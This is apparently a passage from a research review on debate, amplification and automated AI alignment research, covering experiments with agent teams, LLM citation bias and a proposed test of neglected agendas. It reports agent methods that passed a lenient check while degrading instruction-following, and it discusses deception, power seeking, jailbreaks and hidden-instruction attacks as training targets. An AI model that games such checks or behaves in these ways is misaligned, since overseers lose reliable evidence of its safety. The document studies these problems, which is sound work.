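### Debate and amplification after 2023

In November 2023, a review of alignment agendas on LessWrong put debate in a "graveyard" of ideas that seemed dead. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei had proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides who is right. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than defending one. The proposal's only machine experiment used pictures of handwritten digits, because language models could not yet argue well. Carlsmith lists the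 proposal as conceptual research, but also cites such work as an example of ideas that later became testable.

Debate was presumed dead only briefly. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues gave language models a story and had them debate questions about it in front of judges who could not read it. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate, and language model judges improved from 48% to 76%. A Google DeepMind team led by Zachary Kenton found more mixed results the same year. Debate helped when the debaters had information the judge lacked, as in Khan's test, but did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

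In 2025 Irving and three colleagues at the AI Security Institute sketched how debate might support a full argument that an AI system is safe. A year later, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Irving and two colleagues still treated debate as one of the leading proposals, but thought it might fail for the tasks that worried them most. Debate divides a question into parts meant to be simple enough for a person to judge, but some of those parts may still be too hard. It also has no good method for combining many uncertain pieces of evidence that share assumptions.

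Iterated amplification, also from 2018, was in the graveyard too. A person uses several copies of an AI to answer the parts of a hard question. Developers then train a new AI to give the combined answer directly, and repeat the process with the better AI. A related proposal, recursive reward modelling, has AI systems help people judge the work of other AI systems. The review itself noted that amplification and debate continued under other names, such as research on AI-written critiques.

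That research soon produced practical results. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code. For code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred its critiques to those of human contractors in 63% of cases. The model provided a single round of help, but the original proposals depend on many rounds in which each AI helps to train or judge the next. Bowkis and colleagues think it is unclear whether either proposal would work for the hardest research tasks.

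Neither idea is a good example of recovery. Debate, like Gallager's codes, needed better machines before anyone could test it at a useful scale. But engineers had largely forgotten Gallager's codes, whereas Irving was still working on debate and the researchers who tested it knew where it came from. A written proposal helped them agree on what to test, but debate's revival did not depend on a stranger finding the text, as the revival of an agenda with no living supporters would.

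## Experiments with AI researchers and human ideas

Human researchers continued the work on debate and amplification, but an agenda without supporters is worth writing down only if AI systems do better work when they have the text. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* describes the closest test so far, a 2026 experiment in which some teams of AI agents received an idea written by a person and others chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well.

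### How the agents worked

The experiment covered ten alignment failures, which are kinds of bad behaviour that researchers can already measure in language models. They include deception, power seeking, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safety training). For each failure, the agents had to find a way to train a small open model to show less of that behaviour.

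Each run began with a literature review. Four agents searched the web and wrote an entry for each relevant method, explaining how it works, when it should help and how to reproduce it. Five research agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the review, propose a method, describe it in a short paper and train the model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the result and posted it where the other agents could see it and reuse the code.

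The score on each test is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves. If the untrained model scores $b$, the trained model scores $s$ and a perfect score is 1, this share is

$$\frac{s-b}{1-b}$$

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.7 has closed 25% of the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues used several tests for each failure and took the geometric mean of the percentages closed. With two tests, a method that closes 40% of the gap on one and 10% on the other scores 20%, and a method that makes no improvement on one of them scores zero. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

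The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures, including on tests they had never seen. But the check for damage was lenient, and the winning methods made every model worse at following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of the ten failures.

### Thirty runs with a human idea and thirty without

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on one of the failures. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the researchers could spend up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favored the agents, which tried roughly 150 methods per failure and learned from the results, while the researchers could not revise their ideas. The agents' best result was also likely to be partly luck, because it was the highest of roughly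 150 noisy scores.

The more useful comparison is between two sets of 30 new runs. In one set, each run started from one of the human ideas. The agents had to implement it faithfully and then improve it, but could abandon it after a fair try. In the other set, the agents chose their own direction. The two sets reached similar scores after trying the same number of methods.

Chen and colleagues point out that both groups had read the same literature, which already contained many human ideas. The experiment tested whether one more idea from a specialist adds anything to that literature, so its result does not mean that human ideas are useless to AI researchers.

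Their deception example shows why it might not. At their core, the best human idea and the agents' winning method both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as when asked plainly. Both write-ups cited the same two earlier papers on closely related training methods. The researcher and the agents probably reached similar ideas because they started from similar reading.

The literature itself may have helped the agents more. In a separate test on sycophancy without internet access, agents closed 29.4% of the gap with the literature survey and 20.7% without it. This evidence is weak because each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs differed by more than these two figures do. An important difference between an unpopular agenda and the 30 ideas is that agents would be less likely to arrive at the agenda from mainstream papers.

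### Variety and novelty

The agents tended to settle on one approach. 98% of their methods for sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and 95% of their methods for power seeking used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature on each failure.

They sorted the methods into families and measured variety by Shannon entropy, which is 0 bits when every method belongs to one family and 3 bits when eight families are equally common. Across the ten failures, variety stayed flat or declined slightly even as scores kept rising. On average, runs reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of the run. Chen and colleagues call this quarter the exploratory phase, but most searches make their largest gains early, whether or not their methods are varied.

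A further experiment on jailbreaks changed the variety directly. Seven teams received no human idea, seven received one idea shared by all five agents, and seven received five different ideas, one per agent. The teams with five ideas started with more variety than those with one (1.9 bits against 1.5) but lost this advantage within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, which roughly corresponds to ten of every eleven methods coming from the same family. The teams without human ideas finished highest, though the differences were within the margin of error.

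This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to add an unusual research agenda to such a system as one suggestion among several, because agents that share a score will drop a suggestion once something else scores better. Dropping it is sensible if the score measures what matters, but an agenda may be unpopular because it concerns something the usual tests don't measure.

Chen and colleagues also tried forcing the agents to be original by rerunning the search on two failures with a filter. Another model searched the web and rejected any method that a researcher could easily have predicted from the literature. The winning methods then scored much higher for novelty on a scale of 1 to 100, partly because the filter selected for novelty. The researchers tested these methods with Petri, an audit in which an AI invents new situations to provoke the bad behaviour.

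| | Sycophancy | Power seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of human ideas | 36 | 41 |
| Novelty of the winner, no filter | 39 | 42 |
| Novelty of the winner, with filter | 64 | 66 |
| Effect of the filter on the main score | Better | About the same |
| Effect of the filter on the audit | Worse | Much better |

For sycophancy, the novel method did better on the tests the agents were optimising, but in the audit it was barely better than no training. For power seeking, it did no better on those tests, but the trained model behaved far more safely in the audit. Two reruns are too few to establish whether novelty helps on average, but they show that agents can leave the standard approach without lowering their main score if something makes them do so. An instruction to pursue a neglected agenda might have the same effect.

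### Vague directions and detailed ideas

An earlier experiment found that giving agents different starting directions clearly helped. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to train a strong model using only the judgments of a weaker one. The task stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

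Each agent on one team had its own research direction, while the agents on another team had none. The directions were deliberately vague. Anthropic's examples include using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and changing how much weight each piece of training data receives. The directed team improved much faster and finished with a higher score. The undirected agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as having the model learn from its own outputs.

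Detailed ideas worked much less well. During development, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before the research began. Many of the ideas were alike, and others sounded principled but failed in practice. Agents that had committed to them wasted computing time. These were Claude's ideas rather than people's, and Wen and colleagues did not test this result at full scale.

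The results of the two experiments seem to conflict on whether variety helps. One possible reason is that Wen's directions left the agents free to change their plans, while Chen's human ideas were detailed proposals for the agents to implement first. The literature survey in Chen's experiment may also have drawn the agents back towards standard methods. Luck could explain part of the difference, because Wen compared only two teams, while Chen's jailbreak experiment had seven teams of each kind.

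If vague directions do help more, an agenda's account of where to look and why may be more useful than its detailed plan. That would support Nesov's claim that even a very incomplete agenda could usefully direct AI researchers.

Wen and colleagues also report that agents succeeded in many directions that the team had expected to fail. Experts' low expectations are one reason agendas stay unpopular, and researchers need to rely on those expectations less when an agent can try a direction for about $22 an hour. However, methods that scored well did not always carry over to other settings. When the team tried one of the best methods in the company's production training, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise.

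They suggest keeping a searchable record of dead ends, which agents log automatically but people seldom publish. Someone writing up an abandoned research agenda could also list what they tried and why it failed.

Agents can also produce a great deal of research without human ideas. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of agents a topic or field, access to the literature and an instruction to keep making progress. Within weeks, the agents had written research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but estimated that a full review would take them months. In such fields, people with time to judge ideas are now scarcer than ideas, and a neglected research agenda would have to compete for their time.

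### Which papers language models choose

Access to the right text can greatly improve an AI agent's performance. *OpenFrontiers* tested seven agents on 40 recently solved mathematical problems. No agent solved more than seven problems without outside sources, but the best agent solved 27 with web access, nearly always after downloading the published solution. An unfinished research agenda contains no solution to download, though, and agents must first choose to read it.

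Models that suggest references from memory favour famous work. According to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), the real papers that ten models named had a median of 359 to 1,132 citations, depending on the model, while typical papers in the same fields had 50 to 100. Some of this gap is expected, because people also cite well-known papers most often. But *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) describes experiments by Algaba and colleagues in which models exaggerated the human preference for highly cited papers, and also favoured recent ones. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) reports that models preferred papers that develop existing ideas to papers that disrupt them. All these preferences would put an old, uncited and unorthodox text at a disadvantage.

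Models also respond to prestige when they are given the papers to choose from. Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, asked eight models to recommend one of ten papers for each of 250 research questions. They then swapped the information about authors, journals and citations between prestigious and obscure papers, without changing the titles or abstracts. The models changed their recommendation in 39% of cases, and tended to switch to papers that now looked more prestigious. Some of these changes may have been random, because models do not always give the same answer to the same question.

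In a pilot study on three of the models, the prestige of the journal or conference had the most influence, more than twice as much as citation counts. The authors' institutions hardly mattered. Telling models to ignore prestige helped only partly, and a mild version of the instruction made the three most advanced models more likely to change their choice. Jinadu and colleagues also found that mentions of prestige in the models' explanations fell much faster than its influence on their choices.

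Hiding signs of prestige does not stop AI models from concentrating their citations on a few papers. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) describes a test with invented author names, random dates and no citation counts. Models could cite up to 10 of 30 papers, and their choices were much more concentrated than those of human experts. Different models favoured the same papers, so even the best mixture of eleven models left more than half of the excess concentration. Asking a second model would therefore be of limited help.

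Chupilkin (2026), in *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, showed AI agents the titles and abstracts of all 114 research articles that a leading economics journal published in 2025. Each agent could choose to read as many as it liked. When 500 agents chose independently, they left 24 articles unpicked. When another 500 could see how often earlier agents in their group had picked each article, they left 41 unpicked. In a second experiment, Chupilkin gave some randomly chosen articles five selections at the start. Later agents picked these articles 60% of the time, compared with 14% for the others. An article could therefore stay unread simply because no agent had happened to choose it early on.

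Search tools help agents reach obscure work, but there is less evidence that they make agents use it. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) reports that a system which reads a whole paper, writes its own search queries and follows citation links found about ten times as much of the relevant literature as a plain keyword search. However, citation links cannot lead to a text that nobody has cited. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), agents cited pages from higher-ranked websites than those in their search results as a whole, so some of the narrowing toward higher-ranked websites happened after the search.

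Live search also made little difference to how GPT-5.1 used its sources. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) found that about 10% of GPT-5.1's citations contrasted a paper with other work, with or without search. The figure for human citations was 33%, but only because the sample was chosen to contain equal shares of supporting, contrasting and neutral citations. Contrasting citations matter for heterodox agendas, which people often cite to contrast them with the standard view.

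None of these three studies measured whether search weakens the preference for highly cited papers. The Erdős searches found obscure papers, but the model had an exact question that each paper answered. Someone with an unpopular research agenda would probably do better to get it into documents that agents must read than to rely on agents finding it.

### Is research becoming narrower?

If human research is concentrating on fewer topics, more ideas will lie outside the literature AI agents mostly learn from. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, studied 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They took the ten most distinctive words in each abstract and calculated a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all words are equally common and approaches 1 if a few words account for nearly all the use. The coefficient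 stayed near 0.26 until 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and rose to 0.33 by 2025. Over the same eight years, AI's share of the papers grew from 40% to more than 55%.

Lu and colleagues also counted 918,862 cases in which a researcher's main subfield changed, and 54% of these moves were into AI. The other 46% include every move out of AI, so AI's net gain could have been as little as 8% of all moves.

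Their larger claim is that each breakthrough uses up the variety of ideas that the next one could come from. To test this, they counted a noun as an idea if it appeared in at least ten papers a year for two years in a row. *Study of 7.2 million papers* (Popular AI, 2026) objects that researchers can develop new methods and describe them in old words, and that the study cannot separate the Transformer's effect from growth in computing power and investment. Both objections are good, and the rise in concentration is much better supported than the claim that ideas are running out.

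Other measurements also show computer science narrowing, but with different timing. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) measures how much papers differ from one another. It finds that variety in computer science has declined almost steadily since long before 2022, and slightly more slowly since 2021, while variety in physics and mathematics has hardly changed. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (2026) finds that papers in computer science, medicine and physics now cover narrower topics but draw on a wider range of earlier knowledge. The sudden break in 2017 may therefore depend on how one measures variety.

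Using AI may narrow research. The University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise* describes a study of more than 40 million natural science papers, in which research that used AI covered a nearly 5% narrower range of topics. Scientists who adopted AI published three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who didn't. This may be because productive scientists adopt AI sooner, but if AI increases output and citations, individuals have good reason to use it even if science as a whole becomes less varied.

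Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, measured the variety of ideas that AI agents produce. They gave agents sets of five related papers, asked them to propose something new, and collected 219,655 ideas across 12 fields. The ideas were 7.5% less spread out than human papers on the same subjects. They were also closer to the five starting papers than later human papers citing those five were, although most of the agents could search for more literature. Four of the five underlying models were fairly small, but ideas from the fifth, GPT-5.4, had the largest shortfall in variety.

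This tendency could hurt or help a neglected agenda. Agents are unlikely to reach it from mainstream papers, but if they start from the agenda itself, they may stay close to it and develop it. Chen's teams did not stay close to their human ideas, probably because they had a score to maximise, unlike Tang and Yang's agents.

### A test with neglected agendas

Chen's and Wen's experiments used problems where a program could score every attempt. The human ideas in Chen's experiment came from active researchers and drew on current literature. Neither experiment involved an agenda that the field had ignored for years, or the kind of conceptual work that worries Bowkis and colleagues because people cannot reliably judge the results.

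A better test would start with about 40 agendas that are several years old and have had little follow-up. The organisers should select them by a fixed rule, so that they do not pick their favourites. Catalogues that count the papers on each agenda, such as *Black-box safety (understand and control current model behaviour)*, would help identify candidates. Agents would then work on the question behind each agenda under four conditions, without access to the open web.

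| What the agents receive | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|
| The question alone | Whether they reach the idea without the text |
| The question and a large library that includes the agenda | Whether they find the agenda and choose to use it |
| The question and a two-sentence summary of the agenda | Whether a vague direction is enough |
| The question and the full agenda | Whether the full text adds anything |

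One difficulty is that the models' training data probably includes many published agendas. The organisers could therefore add unpopular agendas that people have written down but never published. If the full text helped much more with the unpublished agendas than with the published ones, that would suggest the models had already learned the published ones in training.

Judging the results is harder. The organisers could ask for work that others can check, such as a proof, a counterexample or a prediction about how models behave, and test the predictions on models the agents had not used. They should not judge an agenda by a single score. When Chen and colleagues scored a team on one test of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in documents, its winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. The same method closed 2.0% of the gap on a second, related test and made the model worse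 on a third.

When nobody can test the results, a panel that includes critics of the agenda could rate them without knowing which text the agents had received. The organisers would also insert deliberately flawed arguments to measure how often the panel accepts bad work. Panel members might still recognise an agenda from its vocabulary.

The experiment would need to be large. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of runs produce something useful without the agenda and 20% do with it. Detecting that difference with 80% probability would take about 200 runs per condition, or 800 in all. Chen's 30 runs per group would usually have missed it. Because runs on the same agenda are not fully independent, somewhat more than 800 would be needed.

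At Chen's rate of $4 an hour, 800 agents working for 48 hours each would cost about $154,000, plus the cost of any experiments they ran. If experts spent four hours judging each result, at the $150 an hour Chen paid researchers, the judging would cost $480,000. A single round could also miss ideas that current models are too weak to develop, just as the computers of the 1960s were too slow for Gallager's codes. The organisers could keep the agendas and judging rules and repeat the test with later models.
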